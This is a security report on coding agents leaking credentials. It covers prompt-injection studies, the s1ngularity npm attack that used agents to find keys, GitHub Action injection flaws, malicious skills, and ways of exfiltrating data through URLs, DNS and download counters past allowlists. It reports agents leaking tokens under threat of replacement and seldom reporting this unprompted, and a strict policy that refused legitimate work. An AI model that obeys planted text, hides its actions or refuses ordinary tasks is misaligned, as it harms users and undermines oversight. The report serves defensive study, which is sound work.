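| Markers labelling web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| The rule and the markers together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| An allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |

The attacker's text still fooled the agent every time, but the allowlist blocked every request. The researchers chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list, which partly explains the perfect score. Lan and colleagues point out that a real attacker could take over a permitted site, or use one that redirects visitors elsewhere.

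The researchers also tested filters that inspect the content of outgoing requests. No data got out, but the results are hard to interpret because such a filter should block attempts without affecting whether the model makes them. With a filter for words such as "password", the agent tried to send data in only 23.3% of runs, and with a filter for random-looking strings it never tried at all. The researchers suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings because of the monitoring, but the filter as described gave the model no way to know it was being monitored.

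Fu and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading error messages had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which still carried out 94.7% of attacks. GPT-5.4-mini carried out 66.0% with the same warning. A detailed policy worked much better. It prohibited whole classes of action, such as reading secrets or sending local information to outside addresses, however the request was framed. Under this policy, attacks succeeded in 6.0% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3% with GPT-5.4-mini.

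To measure how much the policy interfered with legitimate requests, the researchers paired each attack with one that used a similar ability. Under the policy, Sonnet 4.5 completed 60.7% of the legitimate requests and GPT-5.4-mini only 20.7%. The policy blocked the API key attack in every trial, but neither model ever completed the legitimate request paired with it, which was to add a health-check item to the to-do list through the application's API. Developers would probably remove a policy that made their agent refuse requests like that.

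The policy failed this way because the same action can be legitimate or malicious depending on who asked for it. Both papers therefore propose tracking where text came from. Lan and colleagues suggest marking everything from a web page as tainted and following the mark into any request the page influenced. The system could then block the request or ask the user about it, even if it carried only four characters of a key. But a model's output may depend on anything in its context, so a strict version would mark nearly every request an agent made after reading the page. Fu and colleagues would restrict which actions a message from another team's component can trigger. Neither group has built its proposal.

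### A token in exchange for help

An agent may also give up a secret after its user has told it not to. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes an experiment from an internal hackathon at the technology company AE Studio. A coding agent had to repair a broken pricing service and keep a token secret. It could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but they would help only if it posted the token and ran their setup script.

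In 181 trials, the agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. The coding agent had a clear rule and a reason to break it. The other agents made their demand openly, so the coding agent could comply without mistaking an attacker's text for its user's instruction.

In some trials the researchers told the agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. With this threat, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without it. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* also describes 49 runs in which the researchers did not mention the forum. The agents opened it in 80% of these runs and signed up in 59%. Three of them posted the token, and five ran the script.

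In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) found that agents in a simulated social network of thousands violated privacy more often over several rounds of conversation than in a single exchange. A test with only one request for a secret may therefore miss leaks that occur when other agents keep asking.

AE Studio tested nine models, and they behaved very differently. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every demand in 50 trials, though this doesn't rule out a low rate of compliance, since a model that complied 5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of refusing 50 times in a row. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked tokens. Providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the Claude model refused the task altogether. The 15% is therefore an average over an unusual mix of models, not a rate for any one of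 them.

The agents rarely reported what they had done unless asked. Of 43 that posted the token, eight told the user unprompted, and all 43 confirmed it when the researchers asked directly. Of 117 that ran the script, 15 told the user unprompted and 109 confirmed it when asked. These counts must include runs outside the main 181 trials, since 15% and 24% of 181 are only about 27 and 43. Asking directly at the end of a session might reveal leaks that the agent's summary omits, but by then the token is public. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, advises people to assume that outsiders can reach anything the model can.

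### Stronger models and repeated attempts

Anthropic reports much lower rates for its recent models. On the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts. After 100 attempts, adapting to what had failed, they had succeeded in 5–6% of cases.

If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured rate for 100 attempts is lower, even though the attackers could learn from their failures. Rounding alone might explain the difference. A single-attempt rate of 0.06% would appear as 0.1%, and it would give 5.8% after 100 independent attempts.

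Another explanation is that only a few scenarios are vulnerable. Suppose that the attack never works in 94% of scenarios and works once in 60 attempts on average in the other 6%. The overall success rate for a single attempt is again 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 4.9% of scenarios. Further attempts could never raise this above 6%.

Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, show this clustering clearly. VentureBeat reports them from the system card, or published test report, that Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would reach 86% after ten. But it was only 78.6% after 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. With safeguards,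 the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. In the same month, Claude Code sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the pasted prompt. These results are compatible because the benchmark measures resistance to instructions from outsiders, while the pasted prompt came from the user. A low injection rate therefore offers little reassurance about a user who pastes in an attacker's prompt.

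Newer models have continued to improve on these tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports a success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also said in June that Mythos 5, a version of the same model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives more recent figures from a Gray Swan test of indirect injection. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Attacks on Opus 5 also failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tried.

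The attacks and tasks differed from those in Fu and colleagues' study, so the gap between these rates and that study's 94.8% can't be attributed to better models alone. A fair comparison would run the malicious error messages on current models. The closest evidence is the July 2026 evaluation, in which all 720 attempts on Claude Code failed. If those attempts were independent, the true rate is probably below about 0.4%. But they covered only 72 scenarios, and if vulnerability is concentrated in certain scenarios, ten failed attempts in one are little evidence about the others.

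Even a very low rate can be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which agent leaks. If 10,000 agents read the same poisoned documentation and 0.1% of them obey it, about ten will send out their users' secrets.

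## Poisoned packages and pull requests that use the agent to collect secrets

On 26 August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about 6 million installs a week. When a developer installed one of these versions from npm, a script copied the developer's keys. It also looked for a coding agent on the machine and used the agent to search for more. The stolen data appeared in public GitHub repositories with "s1ngularity-repository" in their names, which gave the attack its name.

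### From a pull request title to npm

*S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account by Strumpflohner, begins with the project's build pipeline, the set of automated jobs that GitHub runs when someone opens a pull request or releases a new version. One job, which checked pull request titles, inserted each title into a shell command, so any commands in a title would run. The job could access the repository's secrets even when a stranger had opened the pull request, and an old default setting gave it a token that could change the repository.

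The attackers used that token to create a branch with a tampered script and started the publishing job on it. The job held the token for publishing to npm, which the script sent out. The attackers could now publish packages without going through Nx's release process. Official Nx releases carry a signed record of where they were built. The lack of this record helped the maintainers recognise the malicious packages, but npm installs packages without one anyway. The malicious packages stayed on npm for four hours.

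### What the script did

According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the installation script in the malicious packages copied the machine's environment variables and its GitHub and npm tokens. It then checked for the command-line versions of Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, and started any it found with approval prompts turned off. It asked each agent to list files that might hold keys, settings or cryptocurrency wallets. Finally, it used GitHub's command-line tool to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded what it had collected.

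The agent only listed where the files were, and the script copied them. Two of the three versions of the prompt told the agent to leave the files' contents alone. Developers often ask agents to search for files, so a safeguard that examined only the agent's actions would probably not have flagged the search. The agent also received the prompt as if the user had typed it, as it did with the prompt that Anthropic's employee pasted into Claude Code.

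The attackers could have written the whole search into the script. Wiz suggests that using an agent made the malware more flexible and perhaps harder to detect, but less reliable.

### Victims and secrets

Wiz and GitGuardian (2025) both analysed the stolen data, but they worked from different samples, which may explain why some of their figures differ.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims of the first leak | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories with at least one secret |
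| Distinct secrets in the first leak | Over 2,000 | 2,349, about half of them still valid |
| Private repositories the attackers later made public | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |
| Victims with an AI command-line tool | About half | 33% |
| How often the agent's search worked | Under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 machines (26%) |

The leaks in GitGuardian's data span about 15 hours, much longer than the packages were on npm. Some machines were presumably still running copies they had already downloaded.

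GitHub soon took the repositories down, but deleting a repository doesn't revoke the tokens in it. More than 24 hours later, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. On 28 August the attackers began using them to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in those repositories, about 35 times as many as in the first leak, and 11,168 of them were valid. GitHub then revoked the stolen tokens in bulk, which left about 5% working.

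### How often the agents complied

The script tried to use an agent on 366 machines, and the agent wrote the requested list on only 95 of them. Refusals probably explain only a minority of the 271 failures, although GitGuardian suggests that many agents refused, and some did say that the request looked like an attempt to collect credentials. Wiz found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. If a quarter of the agents on the 366 machines had refused, that would be about 92 refusals, a third of the failures.

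Many of the other causes were mundane, such as accounts that had run out of credit or had a broken login. Some installations of Claude would not skip approval prompts until the user had agreed to it. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because the program can access only the project folder by default. In many other cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder, and the script uploaded 14 or 15 harmless files.

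The prompt's wording also mattered. One version described the search as an authorised penetration test (a security test the owner has agreed to), and some models cited that description when they refused.

The agents' searches led to the upload of more than 20,000 files, in which Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets, so the agents added little to what the script took by itself. This result is weak evidence about the next attack, because an attacker could fix several of these faults with a better prompt.

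### Why install-time code escapes network limits

A package's installation script runs as an ordinary program with the developer's permissions. If the developer installs the package from a normal terminal, the agent's sandbox doesn't apply. If the agent installs it, the script runs as a separate process, and Ganesan notes that an agent's own safeguards don't monitor what such processes do. Some victims may not have run an install command themselves. According to Safety, the Nx team discovered that its extension for the VS Code editor had been installing the malicious versions automatically, and released a version without that feature five hours later.

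Restrictions can also start too late. Some services install packages before they restrict the network, as OpenAI's Codex does in its setup phase. A script that runs then can send out any secret it can read. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* describes a flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, that let a repository's settings file run commands on the build machine before the sandbox was ready. Google fixed it in version 0.39.1.

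Even a filter that was already running might not have stopped s1ngularity, because the data went to GitHub, which most developers' allowlists include. The attackers had apparently sent Nx's npm token to a public service for receiving web requests, but that service keeps only 100 records for an anonymous user. Uploading to the victims' own GitHub accounts avoided that limit, and the attackers didn't need their own server. But the script uploaded nothing unless it found GitHub's command-line tool and could create a repository with it, so a sandbox without the developer's GitHub login would have prevented the upload.

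The Nx maintainers no longer keep a publishing token that someone could steal. Their pipeline now proves its identity to npm for each release, and a person has to approve it with a second login factor. Jobs for pull requests from outside contributors also need approval before they run.

### Agents that read strangers' text in the pipeline

The job that let the attackers into Nx contained no AI. Programmers can fix that kind of flaw by storing the title in a variable, which the shell treats as data. In December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* showed that this is not enough when the job runs an agent. Google used Gemini CLI to sort new issues in the program's own repository. The job correctly stored each issue's title and text in variables, but then inserted them into the agent's prompt. The agent had keys for Gemini, Google Cloud and GitHub, and permission to edit issues.

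Daelman's company, Aikido Security, tested the job in a private copy of the repository with fake keys. Aikido filed an issue that described a broken login button and included text disguised as additional project instructions. The agent followed these instructions and put two of its keys in the body of the issue, where anyone could have read them on the real repository. Google fixed the job within four days of Aikido's report.

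One defence is to limit who can start the agent. Anthropic publishes a ready-made job for running Claude Code on GitHub, and Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* counts over 12,000 public workflows that use it. By default, only people who can change the repository may start the job. But *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) found that this check also accepted any GitHub App, a type of automated account that anyone can create and use to open issues on public repositories.

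RyotaK wrote an issue that looked like an error message, the disguise that worked best in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Claude treated the text as a sign that it had failed to read the issue, and tried to recover by following the steps in it. It read the secrets in its environment and wrote them into the issue. An attacker could use two of those secrets to obtain a token that could change the project's code. Anthropic ran a similar job on the repository that holds the ready-made job, so an attacker could have altered the code that every other project was using. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

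### Closing one channel after another

RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example job for sorting issues, which many projects had copied, let anyone start the agent. The job posted a public summary after each run that could expose secrets, so Anthropic turned the summary off by default. The agent could also send data out through a GitHub command for viewing issues, because the command accepted web addresses. Anthropic restricted it to issue numbers. Anthropic also removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude Code starts, and made the job ignore edits to an issue after the run begins. This work continued until April.

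Attacks through other channels appeared the same month. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) describes attacks that used GitHub both to deliver instructions to three agents and to retrieve the stolen keys. According to SecurityWeek, a crafted pull request title could make Anthropic's security review agent publish credentials as a finding or leave them in the job's log.

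Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* describes a later channel, presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, that didn't require the agent to write anything. After Anthropic had removed the agent's shell access, the researcher got secrets out through public download counters on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Claude Code could fetch any address on that site without asking, including files an attacker had uploaded. The site counts each request as a download, so the agent could encode a secret in its choice of requests and the attacker could recover it from the counts. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163.

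Removing secrets from the agent's environment was also difficult. Google tried to do this in Gemini CLI, but a program started by the agent could still read them from its parent process. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned the agent's trust model. The weakness in OpenAI's Codex job for finding duplicate issues was that two runs shared a workspace. SC Media reports that an attacker could use the first run to leave a file of instructions for the second.

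Attackers have also used the method these researchers demonstrated. On 17 February 2026, they exploited a similar misconfiguration in the pipeline of Cline, another coding agent. They used a planted issue title to obtain an npm publishing token, then released an unauthorised version of Cline with it. The earlier attack on Nx also used a stranger's title to get a package onto npm, but it worked through a shell command instead of an agent.

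Wiz recommends assuming that anyone who controls the agent's input will succeed in injecting instructions. That leaves the choice of who may supply input and what the agent can do with it. An agent that sorts issues may only need to add labels, and Daelman advises against giving such agents the ability to write to issues or pull requests. But even a very restricted agent usually holds the key it uses to call the model, unless something outside its environment adds the key to its calls. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system, recommends not letting outsiders start the agent at all.

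### Skills that leak or steal

Unlike the script in the Nx packages, a malicious skill doesn't have to find an agent and start it, because users install skills for their agents to follow. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill keeps its permissions after the user approves it once. Its scripts often run with the user's own rights, and the main community marketplaces don't require a security review.

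*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* measures how often skills expose secrets. The researchers took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large skill marketplace, on 12 February 2026 and randomly sampled 17,022 of its 170,226 skills (10%). They searched the instructions and code for signs of credential handling and found 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate six times with Claude Code in an isolated container containing fake keys. Three runs used an ordinary request, and in the other three the skill also processed malicious text. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

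Of the sampled skills, 520 (3.1%) had confirmed problems; 437 of these were judged careless and 83 malicious. Malicious skills therefore made up about 0.5% of the sample, which suggests there were about 830 on the whole marketplace at that date.

The study defines a leak broadly, as any exposure that a skill's stated purpose doesn't require, even if the secret only reaches the agent's working context. In 394 of the 520 skills, a secret appeared in printed output, and 68 skills sent secrets to an attacker's server. 237 of the careless skills leaked in at most one of their three ordinary runs. The study counted them because they leaked when the researchers added malicious text. Those results depend partly on how well Claude Code resisted the text, and they are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 89.6% of the affected skills leak during normal use.

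On the other hand, the search could have missed leaks. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and it didn't follow a secret that the code copied from one variable to another. A malicious skill could also have stayed dormant during six short runs.

Most of the careless leaks came from ordinary debugging, but 107 skills had credentials written into their files. For about 72% of these, the project's commit messages mentioned an AI assistant. The paper takes this as a sign that assistants spread insecure habits, but gives no comparable figure for skills without credentials in their files. The malicious skills often hid their purpose behind an innocent description. One offered weather forecasts while its code sent the user's credential file to an attacker.

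Other scans give quite different rates. A January 2026 scan cited by Li and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of skills, but it also counted weaknesses such as excessive privileges, which may never expose a secret. Another scan looked only for malicious skills and confirmed 157 among 98,380, or about 0.16%.

The share of skills that are malicious is also a poor measure of how many people they reach. In February 2026, one campaign placed credential-stealing code in at least 1,184 skills on a major marketplace. Another campaign, in July, reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it, and stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-publishing tokens from developers' computers and build machines.

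SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills after the researchers reported them, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials written into the files. But more than 50 independent copies of the repositories still contained credentials that developers had removed from the originals.

A sandbox can limit what a skill does, but the skill format has no binding way to declare which files and servers a skill needs. Li and colleagues argue that users and auditing tools therefore can't tell whether a given sandbox is strict enough. Someone writing an allowlist for a skill has to read its instructions and code to work out which connections are legitimate.

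## How OpenAI Codex limits internet access

The simplest way to stop an agent from sending out a secret is to give it no internet access. OpenAI did this when it launched the cloud version of Codex on 16 May 2025. The agent worked in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers that held a copy of the project. OpenAI cut off the container's internet access before the agent started working.

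OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) gives the reasons for running the agent without an internet connection. The agent can't attack websites for a malicious user, or flood a server with requests or damage a remote database by mistake. It also can't open a malicious web page, so planted instructions can reach it only through the repository, the project's dependencies or whatever else the user put in the environment. If the agent follows such instructions, it can't send out what it finds.

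OpenAI had also trained the model to ignore planted instructions, and it did so in 98% of test cases. But the attacks OpenAI describes were meant to end the task early or make the agent print a particular phrase, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model would have given up a secret.

Eighteen days after the launch, OpenAI updated *Introducing Codex* (2025) to say that users could now give Codex internet access during a task. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, quotes the announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that access was off by default and that people should read carefully about the risks. Access is still off by default, according to OpenAI's documentation, although the pages on cloud settings describe the service as it was before a relaunch in September 2026.

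### Setup with the internet, work without it

A Codex cloud task has two phases. In the setup phase, Codex creates the container, copies in the chosen branch of the repository and runs a setup script that installs the packages and tools the project needs. The script has full internet access. Codex then applies the user's internet settings and starts the agent, which edits code and runs commands until it has an answer and a set of changes for the user to review.

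Users can store a key as a secret or as an environment variable, but only a secret is kept from the agent. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex gives secrets an extra layer of encryption, makes them available only to setup scripts, and removes them before the agent starts. An environment variable stays for the whole task, so any command the agent runs can read it. A token for downloading private packages can be a secret because only the setup script needs it, but a test database password usually can't because the agent needs it to run the tests.

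Removing a secret doesn't remove copies of it. If a setup script writes a package token into a settings file, the file will presumably still be there when the agent starts. Codex also saves the container after setup and reuses it for up to 12 hours. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares the saved container, so a leftover token could end up in a colleague's task.

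Splitting the task into two phases also doesn't protect secrets from hostile packages like the Nx releases of August 2025. Their installation scripts would run during setup, the only phase when both the secrets and an open connection are available.

Even an offline agent produces output that leaves the container. Instructions planted in the repository could get the agent to copy an environment variable into a source file, and the value would become public if the user then opened a pull request on a public project. OpenAI relies on the user to catch this, and the user can review the changes and a log of the agent's commands before opening the pull request.

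Newer features give the agent more access after setup. Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* reports that Codex can test applications in a browser inside its cloud environment, reach private databases through the networking service Tailscale, and receive credentials that expire automatically. An agent needs access to a private database while querying it, so removing secrets at the end of setup can't protect that access. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

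### OpenAI's planted issue under each setting

OpenAI illustrates the risk of turning on internet access with the GitHub issue described earlier, whose script uploads the project's latest commit to an outside server. OpenAI says the script leaks the last commit message. Willison more accurately says it leaks the whole commit, because the command also prints every line the commit added or removed. If a developer had just deleted a password from the code, the upload would include that password.

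Codex's settings determine whether the agent can fetch the issue and whether the upload succeeds. When internet access is on, the user can allow all domains or start with either an empty list or a preset list called "Common dependencies" and add domains to it. The user can also limit the agent to three types of web request, called methods: GET, which requests a page; HEAD, which requests only information about the page; and OPTIONS, which requests a description of what the server accepts. Codex then blocks POST, which is normally used for uploads, and the other methods for changing data. The table shows how these rules apply to OpenAI's example.

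| Setting | Can the agent fetch the issue? | Does the commit get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No | No |
| On, empty list | Only if the user adds GitHub | No |
| On, preset list | Yes | No, because the example's server isn't on the list |
| On, unrestricted | Yes | Yes |
| On, unrestricted, reading methods only | Yes | Not as written, because the script uses POST |

Turning access off stops the agent from reading the issue and from uploading the commit, either of which is enough to prevent this attack. Someone could still paste the issue's text into the request or plant similar text in the repository, but the upload would fail. The preset list and the limit on methods each block the script too, but an attacker could get around the list by choosing a different server and around the limit by using a different kind of request.

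### How a GET request carries data out

A GET request can leak a secret in its web address, just as a request from the built-in web tools can. The page doesn't have to exist, because the attacker only needs the server's log. Web addresses have no fixed maximum length, but nearly all software accepts addresses of up to about 2,000 characters, so a 40-character key easily fits in one request.

Source code takes longer. Addresses allow only certain characters, so the sender first has to encode the data, and a common encoding turns every three bytes into four characters. One megabyte of code then becomes about 1.33 million characters:

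1,000,000 × 4/3 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 670 requests

At ten requests a second, that takes just over a minute. Compressing the code first or using a server that accepts longer addresses would reduce the number of requests. Someone watching the traffic might notice hundreds of strange requests to one site, but a single request containing a key looks much like any other.

Limiting HTTP methods is more useful when combined with an allowlist. An agent that can reach only GitHub and a few package registries could still put a key in a URL on one of those sites, but the attacker can't read the sites' logs. To collect the key, the attacker would normally need the agent to publish something, such as a comment, which takes a POST request. Willison called the advice to restrict methods wise because any domain on the preset list might offer a way to get data out.

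Even then, secrets can leak. In the attack presented at Black Hat in August 2026, the agent only downloaded files from a permitted site, and the attacker read the secret from the site's public download counts.

### The preset list and Rehberger's demonstration

The preset list has 71 domains, most of which belong to package registries, code hosts and the makers of operating systems and programming languages. OpenAI offers the list because finding the right domains can take trial and error, and a build usually fails if it can't reach one of its sources. But a few entries are the general domains of very large companies, which run many services besides package downloads.

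In June 2025, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, searched the list for a domain where an outsider could run a server. He found one that belongs to a cloud provider. Anyone who rents a machine from that provider can give it a name ending in that domain, and Codex accepted such names because the domain was on the list.

Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes how Rehberger then rented a machine, filed a GitHub issue that presented a program as a tool for diagnosing connection errors, and asked Codex to investigate. Codex downloaded the program and ran it several times. The program connected to Rehberger's server, which let him run commands in the container and look through its environment variables.

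Rehberger could look around before deciding what to take, which makes this worse than OpenAI's example, where the attacker has to decide in advance and gets one commit. He could have read any key stored as an environment variable, but Codex would already have removed any value stored as a secret, unless the setup script had left a copy.

Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI on 10 June 2025, and OpenAI closed the report as not applicable the same day. The domain was still on the list in the documentation from before the 2026 relaunch. OpenAI warns users about this kind of attack and tells them to allow only the domains they need. But a user who picks "Common dependencies" probably expects it to permit downloads from known sources, not connections to a machine rented by a stranger.

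Rehberger recommends allowing only the exact domains a project needs instead of using the preset. This would have blocked his server, but users would have to find those domains by trial and error, which the preset was meant to avoid. An attacker could also still adapt Rehberger's attack to a permitted service that accepts uploads.

### Codex on the developer's own computer

Codex also runs locally, as a desktop app, in the terminal or inside a code editor. The commands it runs there have no network access by default, and the operating system enforces this. If a command needs the network, Codex asks the user for approval.

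The local agent can read more secrets than the cloud agent. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the standard settings let commands read most files the user can read, because compilers and build tools depend on files outside the project. OpenAI acknowledges that these may include configuration files with API keys. The network limit is therefore what keeps a command from uploading the keys. It doesn't apply to Codex's own calls to the model, so any key the agent reads still goes to OpenAI.

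A user can permit network access in the settings, but can easily permit too much because network access and the proxy that filters it are separate options. Both are off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that turning on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted access. If the user also turns on the proxy, it blocks every outside destination until the user adds rules.

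| Rule | What it permits |
|---|---|
| example.com | That host only |
| *.example.com | Its subdomains, such as api.example.com, but not example.com |
| **.example.com | Both |
| * | Any public host that no other rule denies |

A rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it. A plain name matches only itself, so a user who listed the cloud provider's domain as a plain name would not have let Codex reach Rehberger's machine.

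The proxy also blocks private addresses, which lead to other programs on the same computer or to machines on the local network. An office laptop may be able to reach internal databases and administration pages that aren't accessible from the public internet. The proxy blocks any hostname that leads to a private address, even if the hostname is on the allowlist.

An attacker can try to get around this check by pointing a hostname to a public address when the proxy checks it, then to a private one when the program connects. Security engineers call this DNS rebinding, after the Domain Name System, which translates hostnames into addresses. OpenAI says its check reduces the risk but can't eliminate it, and advises anyone who expects such attacks to add a filter at a lower level of the network.

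By default, Codex's web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains and doesn't fetch live pages. OpenAI says it does this to reduce exposure to planted instructions. This should also prevent secrets from leaking through web addresses, because no request reaches the site's owner. If the user removes the sandbox, Codex switches to live results by default.

Blocking the network while the agent works doesn't restrict code that runs afterwards. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that changes a formatting tool installed in the project folder. Git often ignores the folder that holds such tools, so the change may not show up in a review. If the developer's editor runs the tool on every save, the altered code runs outside the sandbox, with the developer's internet connection.

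### OpenAI's settings for its own staff

OpenAI (2026) says it doesn't give Codex open-ended outbound access when running it internally. Administrators list expected destinations, which Codex can reach freely, and forbidden ones. Any other domain requires approval. The sample configuration permits OpenAI's own subdomains and a Microsoft login page, and forbids Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. Employees can't override these requirements or switch off the sandbox, and web search has to use the cached index.

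A second model handles many of the approvals. It sees the planned action and some recent context. It can approve low-risk requests by itself, and high-risk ones if it judges that the user authorised them. This reduces interruptions, but it could fail on a prompt like the one an Anthropic employee pasted into Claude Code, where the instruction to send credentials appeared to come from the user.

OpenAI stores the login credentials for Codex's command-line version and its MCP servers in the operating system's protected keyring, so they aren't in a plain text file that a command could print. It also logs prompts, tool results and which requests the proxy allowed or blocked. When security software raises an alert about Codex, another agent uses these logs to work out what the user asked for, and staff then review its analysis.

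Some of the internal settings are looser than the defaults. The sample configuration lets Codex connect to other programs on the same machine and run a few common read-only commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that show a pull request or a server's logs. These commands are unlikely to send a secret out, but a pull request can contain a stranger's instructions, and logs often contain passwords. OpenAI reports no figures on how often the policy has blocked a real leak.

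### Defaults in other hosted agents

Other companies' cloud agents start with some internet access.

| Agent | Default while the agent works |
|---|---|
| Codex cloud | No internet |
| Claude Code on the web | Package registries and other listed domains |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list |
| GitLab Duo | A fixed baseline and any domains the customer approves |

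Anthropic's *Cloud environments* lists three levels of access for Claude Code on the web: None, Limited and Full. A new environment starts at Limited, with a default list of more than 100 entries. The list includes wildcard entries for several cloud providers whose customers can create their own storage, so it has much the same weakness as OpenAI's preset. It also doesn't cover traffic to GitHub and to MCP connectors, which takes separate routes that stay open at every level.

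Claude Code on the web handles setup in almost the opposite way from Codex. Its setup script runs before the session loads the environment variables, and Anthropic doesn't attach stored network secrets to the script's requests. The network access level also applies during setup, so package installations fail if it is set to None. A poisoned package that ran during setup would therefore have access to fewer keys than in Codex and fewer places to send them. Once the agent starts, however, both the environment variables and the network access are available. The better order for a project depends on whether it needs keys only during installation, which suits Codex, or only afterwards, which suits Claude Code.

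Copilot's cloud agent, formerly called the coding agent, runs on GitHub's servers behind a firewall. The firewall's recommended allowlist covers package registries, container registries, certificate authorities and sites for downloading test browsers. GitHub says that the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps, and that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

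Unlike a list of domains, Copilot's firewall lets an administrator permit a single folder on a site. For example, if the administrator permits only one project on the company's package server, Copilot can't reach the other projects there. A rule like this could allow one account on a shared service and block another.

By default, GitLab's agent runs without its sandbox if the sandbox lacks the permissions it needs on the machine, and the only sign is a warning in the log. GitLab 19.6 added an option that makes the job fail instead. Customers who use their own software images can't fully rely on this option, because GitLab checks for the sandbox program inside the image.

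Codex's default is the strictest of these, but it protects only the users who keep it. A developer whose task needs a new package halfway through has to turn access on. The easiest choice is the preset list, which allows roughly the same access as the Claude Code and Copilot defaults. Stricter settings also make some tasks fail, which gives people a reason to loosen them.

### What NVIDIA considers mandatory

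The security team that tests AI systems at NVIDIA lists three controls as mandatory for coding agents. One is to block network access to arbitrary sites, because an attacker would then need another flaw to steal data or control the machine remotely. The other two stop the agent from writing outside the project folder and from changing configuration files. The team bases the list on its own experience and gives no measurements.

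All the defaults in the table block arbitrary sites. But NVIDIA also asks for tightly scoped allowlists, and a list that lets the agent reach any customer of a cloud provider is too broad. NVIDIA also recommends limiting DNS lookups to trusted servers. A lookup can leak data much like a GET request, because a query for a name under the attacker's domain eventually reaches the attacker's name server.

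OpenAI lets its staff approve a type of action for the rest of a session, but NVIDIA says users should approve each exception separately, because an attacker can exploit permission that the user gave for a legitimate purpose. NVIDIA also warns that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. It therefore recommends using a narrow allowlist for routine connections, so that requests are rare, and keeping a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that no approval can override.

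Codex's local sandbox does not meet NVIDIA's recommendation to prevent commands from reading files outside the project. NVIDIA also recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and supplying only those the task needs, because secrets inside it remain at risk even when the network is restricted.

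## How Claude Code's local sandbox filters network traffic

NVIDIA warns that people stop reading approval requests when they see too many. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, using the network or running most shell commands. Within weeks, Anthropic saw that users paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw, which it calls approval fatigue. Its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of requests. Asking had seemed workable because most users are developers, who can read a shell command and judge whether it is dangerous.

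Most of what an agent asks to do is harmless, and a careful user would approve it too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But if users treated malicious requests like all the others, they would refuse only about 7 in 100, which is little protection. The developer on ironPeak who spent half a second on each request probably did little better.

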